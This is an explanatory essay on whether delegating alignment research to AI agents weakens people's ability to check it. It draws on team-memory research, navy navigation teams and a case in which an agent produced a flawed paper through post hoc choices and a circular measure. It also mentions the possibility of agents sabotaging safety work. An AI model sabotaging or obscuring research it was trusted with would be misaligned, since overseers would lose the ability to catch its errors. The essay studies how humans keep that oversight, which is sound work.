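# Whether delegating reasoning to AI weakens researchers' ability to check alignment work

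## What alignment researchers delegate to AI, and what checking it requires

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers now delegate much of this work to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and do some of the reasoning that leads from a result to a conclusion. Delegation here means giving an AI system reasoning or research that a person would otherwise have done. Somebody still has to judge whether the work is right, and one worry is that people who delegate gradually lose the ability to judge it.

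Alignment research produces four main kinds of work. Training methods change how a model behaves, for instance by making it less likely to deceive its users. Evaluations measure such behaviour. Interpretability results describe what happens inside a model when it answers. An overall safety assessment uses all the available research to estimate how likely an AI system is to be safe, and a developer may base its decision to release a model on that estimate.

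Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the labour differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and metrics as conceptual research because AI systems could plausibly automate the rest of an experiment without it, although experimenters do this design work and often find it the hardest part of their job. An agent that automated only the rest could run a faultless experiment on a badly chosen measure.

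### How much of the work AI systems now do

The most detailed public figures come from two developers, and neither separates alignment research from the rest of its work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than humans worked. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

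*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, a figure the company thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers. It asked how much more value they create with AI rather than how much faster they work, because people with AI take on tasks they might otherwise have skipped. But every extra output needs checking whether or not it was worth producing, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

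People have delegated more of the execution than the planning. When Anthropic's economic researchers classified the decisions in sessions with the company's coding agent, they attributed about 70% of planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as what code to write. Those sessions cover many kinds of work, but Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a similar division in alignment research as of April 2026. It reports that models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision, and that developers also use them to interpret other models' internals and audit new models. Some projects delegate more. Anthropic has had Claude search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten measurable alignment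 failures. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picks its own question and produces a finished paper, and concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

### One study from question to conclusion

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was about alignment, specifically the personas (characters) that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

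Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set the question and gave the agent no hints about which approaches were promising. A checker at this stage would need to know what the field has already answered and which new answers would matter. The agent did well at this stage, producing a literature review that impressed the original authors and first hypotheses that resembled their own.

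The first problem was the choice of method. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours. It had tested the first, got some positive results and dropped the other two. Someone who reads only a finished paper sees only the method the agent kept. To find this mistake, a checker needs the log of the run and enough experience to know that the dropped methods were worth testing.

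David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought that the five main traits looked hand-picked and that the training data were small, with little justification for their size or coverage. To notice this, a checker has to know which traits and data a careful researcher might have used instead, and have some sense of how they would have changed the result. Africa also called one measure weak and potentially circular. A measure is circular when the thing that defines a trait also scores it, which guarantees success. The agent had earlier received a related question from an AI reviewer it consulted: how could a fixed list of words measure verbosity rather than topic? To spot problems like these, a checker has to know how the agent computed the measure and what else could affect it.

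The agent's engineering was sound. It debugged its own computing environment, ran its experiments and supplied a script that reproduces every result in the paper. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the logs and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented data. A programmer with no background in alignment could have confirmed most of this.

The conclusion did not hold up. The agent dropped its planned headline finding after an early test gave a null result, and a later comparison with a rival method on the same training budget overturned the paper's new headline claim. Africa, who scored the paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, judged that the results came from post hoc choices (those made after seeing the data) and could not see why the paper's central construct mattered once the rival method performed as well. A checker must know the order in which the agent made its choices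 to spot the post hoc ones, and must keep the original question in mind to see that the construct no longer mattered.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Bias probably doesn't explain their verdict, though, because the agent's AI reviewers had no competing answers and still raised most of the same faults. Those reviewers listed the serious faults among minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. A checker therefore needs both to find faults and to know which are fatal.

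### What different checks can find

Checking the output means reading the paper, code or number for mistakes. Rerunning the work means repeating it with the same code and data to see whether the same numbers come out. Judging relevance means asking whether the result, if correct, bears on the question. The persona paper failed on relevance, but a rerun would not have caught this because it would have used the same hand-picked traits and produced the same numbers.

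Reruns are also the easiest of these checks to automate. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt whole research projects, is organised around verification and counts how often these systems disclose the materials an auditor would want. Such disclosure makes inspection and reruns possible, but judging relevance still requires someone with the knowledge to do it.

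That judgement is harder for some tasks than for others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Proving a mathematical result is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether the proof works. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy, because reasonable experts may differ. People can still check some fuzzy tasks well. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although few could write down the rule. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers to such a task helps little if they share the flaw.

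Alignment has many such tasks because researchers cannot directly observe what they care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers use stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the system in question. That judgment is fuzzy, and Cotton-Barratt notes that conceptual research offers no verifiable signal of progress.

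One response is to delegate only tasks that can be scored numerically. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends this for tasks such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and leaves people to decide which metrics are worth improving. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, likewise worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. However, Bowkis and colleagues point out that a task like automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to expose its faults, looks well defined but requires many small judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. The agent makes those judgements, and they affect whether the experiment is valid.

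### Relying on work one cannot check

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) examines a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then analysed the data, and one of them spent some 60 person-years on about a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig argued that they could still be rational in believing it, because a person without evidence for a claim can have good reason to think that somebody else did the necessary inquiry.

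Hardwig added the condition that the chain of appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. He also thought bias and bad faith were less dangerous among peers than between experts and laypeople, since peers can test one another's arguments. Delegation to AI makes both points harder to rely on, because the evidence for a result may be in an agent's logs that no person has read, and peers can test an argument only while they have the competence to do so.

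Philosophers disagree about whether this is a new problem. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that it is. On the view Koskinen takes to be standard, scientists may rely on an instrument they do not understand if someone trustworthy understands it and answers for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an opaque AI system, and that the system itself cannot take responsibility. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that dependence on AI in science poses no novel problem, and offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample.

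AlphaFold2 is a favourable case because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. Crisp alignment tasks are similar, so the reply has force for them. A research agent is in one respect less opaque than AlphaFold2, since people can read its code and logs. On hard-to-supervise tasks, researchers have no measured answer to compare with, so checking depends on human judgement. Delegation adds most to the old dependence on these tasks, and it would add more if it also weakened that judgement.

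### The claim as a chain

The claim that it does so has four links:

1. Delegation blurs a group's record of who knows what and who has checked what.
2. People then practise less, and misjudge how much they understand.
3. As a result they catch fewer errors in AI-produced work.
4. Wrong results enter decisions about safety.

Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the others hold. Researchers might lose track of who knows what but keep their own skills. They might lose skill but still catch as many errors, if better tools compensate. A second review might catch an error that the first missed. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance.

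The developers' published evidence bears mostly on the first two links, and only loosely. OpenAI reports fewer posts in a main channel where its researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Colleagues evidently ask each other less, but this doesn't show that they know less about each other's expertise. One Anthropic employee had not written code for about five months, and another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual remarks that the company selected. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 perspective in *Nature*, argues that scientists who trust AI to overcome their own limits may come to believe they understand more than they do. This is a reason to expect the second link, but the paper does not measure it in alignment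 teams.

The persona study gives mixed evidence on the third link. Africa caught the faults, but only after months of work on the same question, and a reviewer who had delegated the question from the start would have lacked that preparation. On the fourth link, Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments could be misleading even if no agent sabotages the work. Such a failure would not by itself show that the chain holds, because people can miss errors on hard-to-supervise tasks without having lost any skill.

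## How groups keep track of who knows what

Few research teams write down who knows what, but most members know which colleague understands the training data and which one remembers why an evaluation had to run twice. A transactive memory system is a group's shared way of dividing knowledge among its members and retrieving it through them. Each member's beliefs about who knows what are called that member's directory. The first link in the chain is the claim that delegation makes these directories less clear. Whether that would matter depends on how directories form and what they help a group do.

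Daniel Wegner, a social psychologist, introduced the theory of transactive memory with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel in 1985 to explain how couples remember things. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) compared a couple to two computers with separate memories. Each computer can use the other's memory if it keeps a short, current record of what the other contains. Likewise, people need only a rough idea of what their partner knows in detail. *Transactive Memory Systems*, a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011), lists anaesthesia teams, air traffic controllers and software developers among the groups to which researchers have since applied the theory.

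### Storing a fact and finding it again

Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, named three processes: allocating information to members, updating the directory of who knows what, and coordinating retrieval. Suppose a team of four is testing whether a model lies to its users, and someone notices that the scoring program counts a refusal to answer as an honest answer. The team first has to allocate this fact to a member. They might discuss who should keep track of it, but more likely everyone assumes Ana will, because she wrote the program. Ana then remembers the details, such as which version has the fault and which runs it affected, while the other three remember only that Ana knows about scoring problems.

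Two months later, Ben sees a suspiciously high honesty score. He consults his own directory, asks Ana, and learns about the fault, so the group has used a fact that Ben had not known himself.

Each step can go wrong. All four might assume that somebody else is keeping the details, or Ana might forget them. Ben might ask the wrong person or not ask at all. If he doesn't ask, nobody would notice a failure, because a high score with no known fault looks like a good result.

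Many researchers define a transactive memory system as a shared understanding of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon consider this definition incomplete, because four people who all know the same things, and know that they do, would meet it without dividing any labour. The full theory also requires that members know different things and that they allocate, store and retrieve knowledge through one another. These exchanges also change what the group knows. When Ben and Ana combine his odd score with her knowledge of the fault, they may realise that last quarter's comparison between models was invalid, which neither could have worked out alone. Wegner and his co-authors called such new knowledge an integration.

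The directory in Wegner's theory lists who knows what. A team that has to vouch for its results also needs to know who has checked each one. Ana may understand the scoring program better than anyone, even though nobody has reviewed it. A colleague who assumes the program is sound because of her expertise is confusing her knowledge of the program with a review of it.

### How a directory changes

People start by guessing who knows what. Wegner and colleagues suggest that strangers infer each other's knowledge from age, sex and other visible traits. Experiments that Lewis and Herndon review confirm that people use gender stereotypes this way and divide tasks accordingly. In a research team, people probably make similar guesses from job titles.

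Group members replace these guesses with better information in several ways. They may agree that one of them will take responsibility for a topic, learn about each other's strengths from conversation, or notice that they know less about something than a colleague does. They also assume that whoever encountered some information first, spent the longest with it or saw it most recently knows the most about it. In a laboratory, all of these cues usually point to the person who ran the experiment. Assuming that this person knows the most about it is reasonable if they worked through its details, but less so if they only launched an agent.

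Group members update much of what they know about each other's expertise by talking. Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, reviewed 64 empirical studies and concluded that transactive memory systems form through communication about expertise. In field studies, groups that communicate more also have more developed systems, although these studies don't establish which came first. In laboratory studies, teams were also more likely to develop a system when members asked about each other's roles and described their own.

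OpenAI reports that its researchers post fewer requests for technical help, which could leave them knowing less about each other's expertise. Asking a colleague a question also shows the asker what that colleague knows. Researchers who ask an AI system instead may get the answer without learning this. Still, a researcher's mental directory of who knows what becomes inaccurate only when the facts change, so a stable team could ask far fewer questions and keep accurate directories for a long time, but a team whose members change projects every few months could not.

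A directory can also be wrong from the start. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* describes a directory's basic entry as a link between a task, the expertise it needs and a person. It distinguishes accuracy, meaning whether members are right about each other's expertise, from sharedness, meaning whether they hold the same picture. A team can have one without the other. For example, all four members of the team might name Ana as the expert on measuring dishonesty when she is really an expert on the scoring software. They would agree on whom to ask and find her quickly, but get poor advice.

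### Couples with an imposed division of topics

To test whether couples have such an arrangement, the 1991 experiment tried to disrupt it. Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples who had been dating exclusively for at least three months. They kept some people with their partners and paired the others with an opposite-sex stranger from another couple. Each pair had to memorise items from seven topics: science, food, spelling, alcohol, history, television and psychology. In half of the conditions, the experimenters told each member which topics to remember. They based each division on an earlier participant's answers about who knew more, so it would resemble a natural division but not be tailored to the pair.

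The pairs studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined word or phrase, for about eight minutes without talking. They expected to be tested together, but after they had spent five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated them and asked each person to write down every underlined item they could remember. The table gives the average number of items that at least one member of each pair recalled.

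| | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Assigning topics reduced the couples' recall by about a quarter. Strangers did slightly better with assigned topics, but not significantly so. (The paper also gives the strangers' scores as 25.43 and 30.78, which show the same pattern.) The evidence for this reduction is stronger than the evidence that couples outperform strangers when no topics are assigned. That advantage was significant only on a one-sided test, and Wegner and colleagues call it not particularly robust.

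They concluded that the couples already had their own division and that the assigned one interfered with it. Two other results support this conclusion. When partners said separately which of them knew more about each of seven topics, they agreed on 5.52 on average. Pairs of strangers agreed on 4.04, and chance would give 3.5. The assignment also had no effect on how much of the puzzle the couples completed, so it had not simply distracted or annoyed them.

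How the interference worked is much less clear. Members of couples did significantly worse than members of stranger pairs only on topics that they regarded as their own and that the experimenters had also assigned to them. They recalled 17% of these items, compared with 28% for members of stranger pairs, though only 21 pairs supplied complete data for this comparison. One would expect couples to have trouble with topics assigned to the wrong partner instead, and Wegner and colleagues had not predicted the result. They suggested that making a habit explicit might disrupt it, much as a tennis stroke falters when the player analyses it.

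The published averages also give little sign that couples divided the list between them. In couples without assigned topics, each partner recalled 18.90 items on average and the couple recalled 31.40 different ones, so both partners must have recalled about 6.4 of the same items. Two people who each remembered 18.90 of 64 items at random would have about 5.6 in common, and a couple that had split the list would have fewer. Some items are easier to remember than others, which raises the overlap and could hide a modest split. But the couples' advantage seems to have come from each partner remembering more, and Wegner and colleagues also attributed the effect of assignment to individual memory.

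The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who know each other well have expectations about who handles what, and that an outsider's plan can disrupt those expectations. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because the partners wrote their answers alone and never had to ask each other for a fact.

### Groups that trained together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, extended the theory from couples to work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained alone joined a new one.

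The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. They could have done better for many reasons, such as liking each other more or feeling more like a team, so Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups at work. They looked for three signs of a transactive memory system: whether members remembered different parts of the procedure (specialization), trusted each other's knowledge of radios (credibility) and worked together smoothly (coordination). They concluded that training together had helped mainly by fostering such a system.

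The experiment manipulated how people trained, so the benefit of training together is well supported. The explanation is less certain because the three signs came from how the groups behaved while working, and a group that remembers the procedure well will probably also look smooth and trusting on videotape. The quality of the radio also doesn't show whether a group's members made few mistakes or noticed and corrected each other's, a difference that matters for checking.

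### Groups that kept an outdated arrangement

A group's division of knowledge may no longer suit it when its members change. In a 2007 laboratory study by Lewis and colleagues, groups developed a transactive memory system on an assembly task, then had one member replaced. Lewis and Herndon report that these groups tended to keep relying on their old system and that their performance suffered.

The problem came mainly from how members exchanged knowledge, and less from gaps in what the group knew or in its understanding of who knew it. A better list of experts may therefore not fix it. A team may know that Ana has moved to another project and still pass new scoring problems to whoever sits at her desk. Or Ana may still be there but have stopped reading the scoring program, while her colleagues still take her silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

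When the experimenters coached groups to stop and reflect on what their members knew, the damage disappeared, and these groups performed better than groups whose membership had not changed. A short pause was evidently enough to repair an outdated arrangement, at least on a task where members can see each other's work and can tell from the finished object whether they succeeded. The result also suggests that stable membership has a drawback, because it gives groups less reason to reconsider who knows what.

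The couples were given a new plan, while the assembly groups kept their old plan when a new member joined. In both cases people fell back on an arrangement that no longer fitted. If this carries over to research teams, a directory would be most at risk shortly after a change in who does the work, especially in teams that had worked well together before.

### Measuring a transactive memory system

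Videotaping is impractical in most workplaces, so Lewis turned the three signs into a questionnaire in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (2003). The questionnaire has 15 items, five for each sign, which team members answer on a five-point scale. Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. According to a research summary from UC San Diego, its reliability is above 0.80 for each sign, which means that people who agree with one item about coordination, for example, tend to agree with the other coordination items.

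In one specialization item, members rate whether each of them has specialized knowledge of some part of the project. In one credibility item, they rate whether they trust other members' knowledge of the project. For coordination, they rate whether the team is well coordinated and has few misunderstandings about what to do.

Some items count in reverse. For example, a team gets a lower credibility score if its members wanted to double-check information from each other, and a lower coordination score if it often had to backtrack and start over. This makes sense for a consulting project, where suspicion and repeated work are usually signs of trouble. But a research team whose members routinely verify each other's claims, and reopen an analysis when they find a fault, could score lower than a team that does neither.

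Lewis and Herndon explain that the scale works by inference: if a group has specialization, credibility and coordination together, a transactive memory system is the likely reason. The scale was never meant to measure the accuracy of a directory, and none of the three scores means much alone. A team with a strict schedule and a firm manager may be well coordinated even if its members have no idea what the others know. For the same reason, a fall in one score after a team adopts AI tools would not show that its directories had become worse.

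Direct measures would answer that question better. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) studied groups that continued from one project to the next. It measured how much knowledge each group had, how specialised that knowledge was, how far members agreed on who knew what, and whether they were right. An alignment team could do something similar by asking each member separately who had checked the scoring program, then comparing the answers with each other and with the review records. This would show whether members agreed on who had done the checking and whether they were right.

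### Better performance and better checking

Groups with more developed transactive memory systems generally perform better. Lewis and Herndon describe this finding as consistent across laboratory and field research, and pooled analyses of the wider category of team cognition also find a positive link with performance. But these analyses combine very different things. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) note that an earlier review had found more than 50 terms for team cognition. Some refer to knowing where expertise lies, and others to sharing the same picture of a task. Even a strong average link for the whole category therefore doesn't show how much of it depends on members knowing who knows what.

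The link also varies by task. It is strong for production and assembly but appears rather weak for some other work. Lewis and Herndon propose that a transactive memory system helps most when a task divides into parts, members share a goal, and the group can show that an answer is correct. They expect varied expertise to help less, and possibly to prolong disagreement, when no answer can be shown to be correct. These are proposals for future research, but they fit the experiments, because a group can test whether a radio works.

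If they are right, the benefits seen in the laboratory would carry over better to crisp alignment tasks, such as finding out why a rerun produced a different number, than to judging what an honesty test shows about a future model. The directory would also be harder to correct on hard-to-supervise tasks. When a task has a demonstrable answer, everyone can see who was right and adjust their view of that person's expertise. Without such an answer, a confident colleague with poor judgement can remain the team's acknowledged expert for years.

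Groups don't always need a well-developed system for tracking who knows what. Some emergency response groups coordinate and perform well without the usual features of such a system, even though their membership is fluid and their goals may conflict. Other teams don't use the knowledge they have. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that many teams overlook what their own members know. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that a group needs systems for attention and reasoning as well as memory. For example, Ben's directory doesn't help him until he notices that the honesty score looks odd.

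The most serious gap for the worry about delegation is that most studies measure how much a group remembers or how well it performs, and few count how often one member catches another's mistake. The couples experiment shows why memory and performance measures can't replace that count. Participants wrote down an average of 1.45 wrong items each, but they worked alone, so their partners had no chance to correct them. Across all the pairs, both members recalled about 5 items, while only one of them recalled another 23. Even if the partners had worked together, one would have had to take the other's word on roughly four-fifths of what the pair remembered.

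The theory treats this as an advantage, since a pair that remembers different things remembers more in total. Trust makes the arrangement efficient, because members who double-checked everything would have to learn what their colleagues already know. The same trust can let an error through. If Ana misremembers which runs the scoring fault affected, Ben's directory will still lead him to her, and he will probably use her wrong answer. Repeated collaboration may make this worse. Skilton and Dooley, whose argument Lewis and Herndon summarise, expect people who have often worked together on creative tasks to exchange less information and settle quickly on an inferior solution.

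## How overlapping knowledge catches errors in teams with instruments

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how people catch each other's mistakes on the bridges of US Navy ships, where a small team works out the ship's position every few minutes. He traced numbers as they passed between people and tools, rather than asking what any one navigator knew. His studies are a foundation of research on distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something people do together with their instruments, records and routines.

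Hutchins (1995), who had raced yachts as a navigator, drew on recordings of real operations for *Cognition in the Wild*. He began the fieldwork in 1984 as a civilian scientist at a navy laboratory. *Learning from Error* (Seifert and Hutchins, 1989) describes teams on several ships that made errors at a surprisingly high rate but detected and corrected virtually all of them. An observer who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many errors there had been. The paper gives no counts, so the high catch rate is the judgement of two close observers.

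### One position fix

One person navigates for most of a voyage. When the ship enters or leaves port, a team of up to ten takes over. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* describes the team as spread across four connected areas of the bridge. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the cycle that the team on one helicopter transport ship usually repeated every three minutes.

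Two observers stand on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each observer reads a landmark's bearing (its direction in degrees) from a scale linked to the ship's gyrocompass. They report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart through each landmark. The ship must lie on all three lines, so it is where they cross. Meanwhile, another crew member measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

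An observer who sees a bearing of 156 on the scale but reports 165 probably won't notice the mistake. According to Seifert and Hutchins, observers often act like meter readers, treating a bearing as just three digits, and miss errors they would recognise if they thought about the direction. The recorder then repeats the number, which gives everyone within earshot a chance to question it. Team members caught many errors by monitoring the people around them. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of other people's work that a member can see or hear.

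The plotter is the next person who might catch the mistake. If the landmark is two nautical miles away, an error of nine degrees moves the line by almost 600 metres at the ship. With only two bearings, the plotter might not notice, because two lines will usually cross at a position that looks reasonable. Three lines rarely meet at one point, so they form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. The plotter can then see that something is wrong, but not which bearing is causing it.

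The team periodically compares the fix with radar, satellite readings and an estimate from the ship's speed and course, which can catch errors the plotter misses. In a forum thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who watched this work on navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 adds that a second team elsewhere on the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the others do them and checks whether the result matches the ship's surroundings.

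### Checkers who had done the job

Newcomers to a navigation team start by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting them as they gain skill. Each bearing passes through these jobs in the same order, so the people who receive it have usually done the job that produced it and know how that job goes wrong. Seifert and Hutchins note that nobody seems to have arranged this overlap on purpose and that other kinds of teamwork may not have it.

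In one example of how this experience helps, a ship was directly west of a harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked a point four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster was watching and pointed out that the ship could not go that far and still be back in time. If the ship was already one hour out, it would have needed three hours to reach that point and four to return, arriving at 1900. To be back by 1600, it could have sailed west for only another hour and a half.

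The quartermaster had seen the novice step off the four lengths, so he could work out that the novice had answered the wrong question, namely how far the ship could travel in four hours. Someone who saw only the final mark might have known it was wrong but not why, and would have had less to teach. When a team corrects an error aloud, people who overhear can learn from it too.

Overlapping knowledge has drawbacks. Crew members have to learn more than one job, and watching colleagues distracts them. More overlap can also make their views less independent. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving observers a full compass display so that they think about directions and catch more of their own mistakes, but warn that observers who know what reading to expect may see it because they expect it. Hutchins used computer simulations to test how patterns of communication affect a group, and concluded that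 more communication is not always better.

### The day the gyrocompass failed

All three bearings depend on the gyrocompass, which points to true north and so lets the plotter draw the observers' bearings directly. Once, as the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled it. The observers could then measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, someone had to add to that angle the magnetic compass heading, a correction for that compass's own error, and another for the local difference between magnetic and true north. For example, a landmark 100 degrees to the right of the bow, a heading of 40 degrees and corrections of 2 and 14 degrees give a bearing of 156 degrees. The team had to do this sum for every line while the ship kept moving.

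In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes how the crew searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculation and dividing it up before settling into a stable routine. The routine resembled something a good designer might have produced, but nobody had designed it. The crew thought through some parts deliberately, but the division of labour came largely from individuals adjusting to what their own part of the task seemed to demand. Hutchins argues that the crew as a whole arrived at the solution before any of its members did, and that they may have understood it only afterwards.

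This is one incident, and the conclusion depends on how Hutchins interpreted it. Overlapping knowledge probably helped, because people who know each other's jobs can take over parts of them. The episode also shows that a team's division of labour can change without anyone deciding that it should. Members of a research team might each delegate one more step to an AI system for convenience, without noticing that a colleague used to check that step in passing. The navigators could soon tell from their triangles whether the new routine worked, but a team with no such test could settle into a routine that runs smoothly and misses errors.

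### Settings held in several places

An airliner's crew keeps several copies of the same numbers in the cockpit. As the plane slows down to land, the crew has to extend the slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wings so that they still produce enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Flying too slowly can stall the wings, which is very dangerous near the ground. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins explains how crews of one mid-sized jet keep track of these speeds, drawing on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights as an observer in various cockpits.

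About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. If the display shows 121,600 pounds, the right card is the one for 122,000. That card lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, and a landing speed of 128 knots with them fully extended. The same pilot posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them, and each sets movable markers, called speed bugs, around their own airspeed dial.

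The speeds are now on the card, on two dials and perhaps in both pilots' memories, so the crew can catch an error in one by checking it against another. Before landing, each pilot compares their own markers with the other pilot's and with the card, so a marker at 172 instead of 177 should stand out. The card also shows the weight it applies to and usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so a wrong card is easy to notice. Only some of these comparisons are required, and Hutchins suggests that how many the crew makes may depend on how much time they have and whether things seem to be going well.

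These comparisons mostly catch errors in choosing or copying a number. The card and both dials depend on the same weight display, so if the display were wrong, they would all show the same wrong speeds. A pilot might still notice that the speeds were unusual for that plane, because the pilot's memory of earlier flights doesn't depend on the display. Hutchins describes how the procedure makes checking possible but does not count how many errors crews catch with it.

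### What survives when an agent returns a finished report

The bridge and cockpit cases suggest three conditions for catching an error: other people can see the intermediate steps, the people checking have done the task themselves, and there is a separate way to work out the same quantity. Seifert and Hutchins list attention as a further requirement, and people have less of it to spare when they are busy.

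Suppose an agent takes over the honesty test from Ana and Ben's team. After two days, it reports that the model answered honestly 94% of the time. Its scoring program counts refusals as honest answers, the same fault that Ana's had.

Ben can still check the 94% figure independently, though not from the report alone. The figure may appear in the abstract, a table and a chart, but all three come from the same results file, just as the speeds on the dials come from the same weight. Running the program again would give 94% again. Ben could instead read 50 of the model's answers and judge them himself. If a fifth of all answers were refusals, he would see about ten and could find that the program had scored them as honest. Agents can make some independent checks easier, for instance by writing a second scoring program from the definition of honesty alone, although two programs by the same model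 may share a mistake.

Overlapping knowledge is less effective at catching errors in tasks that are hard to supervise. A ship can only be in one place, so if three plotted bearings form a large triangle, somebody has made a mistake. But two experts can disagree about what a score of 94% implies for a future model without either having made a clear mistake.

At first, teams will still have experienced checkers. Ana has written scoring programs herself, so she might think to ask what happened to the refusals. Navigation teams kept producing people like her because observers went on to become plotters. But if agents write all the scoring programs, newcomers won't learn what to ask by writing them. Ana's experience may also help less with an agent's mistakes than with a junior colleague's. The quartermaster could reconstruct the novice's reasoning because he knew how people approach that problem,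 but an agent may go wrong in ways that no novice would.

A finished report doesn't show the intermediate steps. Navigation has changed in a similar way, because a satellite receiver can display a position without the bearings and the triangle they form on a chart, which might reveal an error. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its receiver lost the satellite signal. *On Your Watch*, which examines the accident, argues that automation creates new ways to go wrong and delays the opportunities to notice errors and recover from them.

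Agents have one clear advantage, which is that they can keep much fuller logs than people do. A spoken bearing is gone in a second, and few researchers write down every analysis they tried. An agent's log can contain every command, version and failed run, and a checker can return to it months later. In principle, this makes an agent's steps more visible than the steps on the bridge were. Gonzalez and colleagues list logging and consistent checks among the strengths of AI systems, and note that people miss routine errors when they are tired.

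But a log helps catch errors only if somebody reads it. On the bridge, people overheard each other's numbers while doing their own jobs, and they took a new position fix every few minutes. Reading a log is a separate task that somebody has to choose to do, often after the agent has built days of work on an early mistake. The person who launched the agent is the most obvious reader but may see little reason to look if the result seems good, much like a pilot who skips an optional check on a smooth approach. There is also a lot to read, since OpenAI's agents already run for more total hours than its researchers work.

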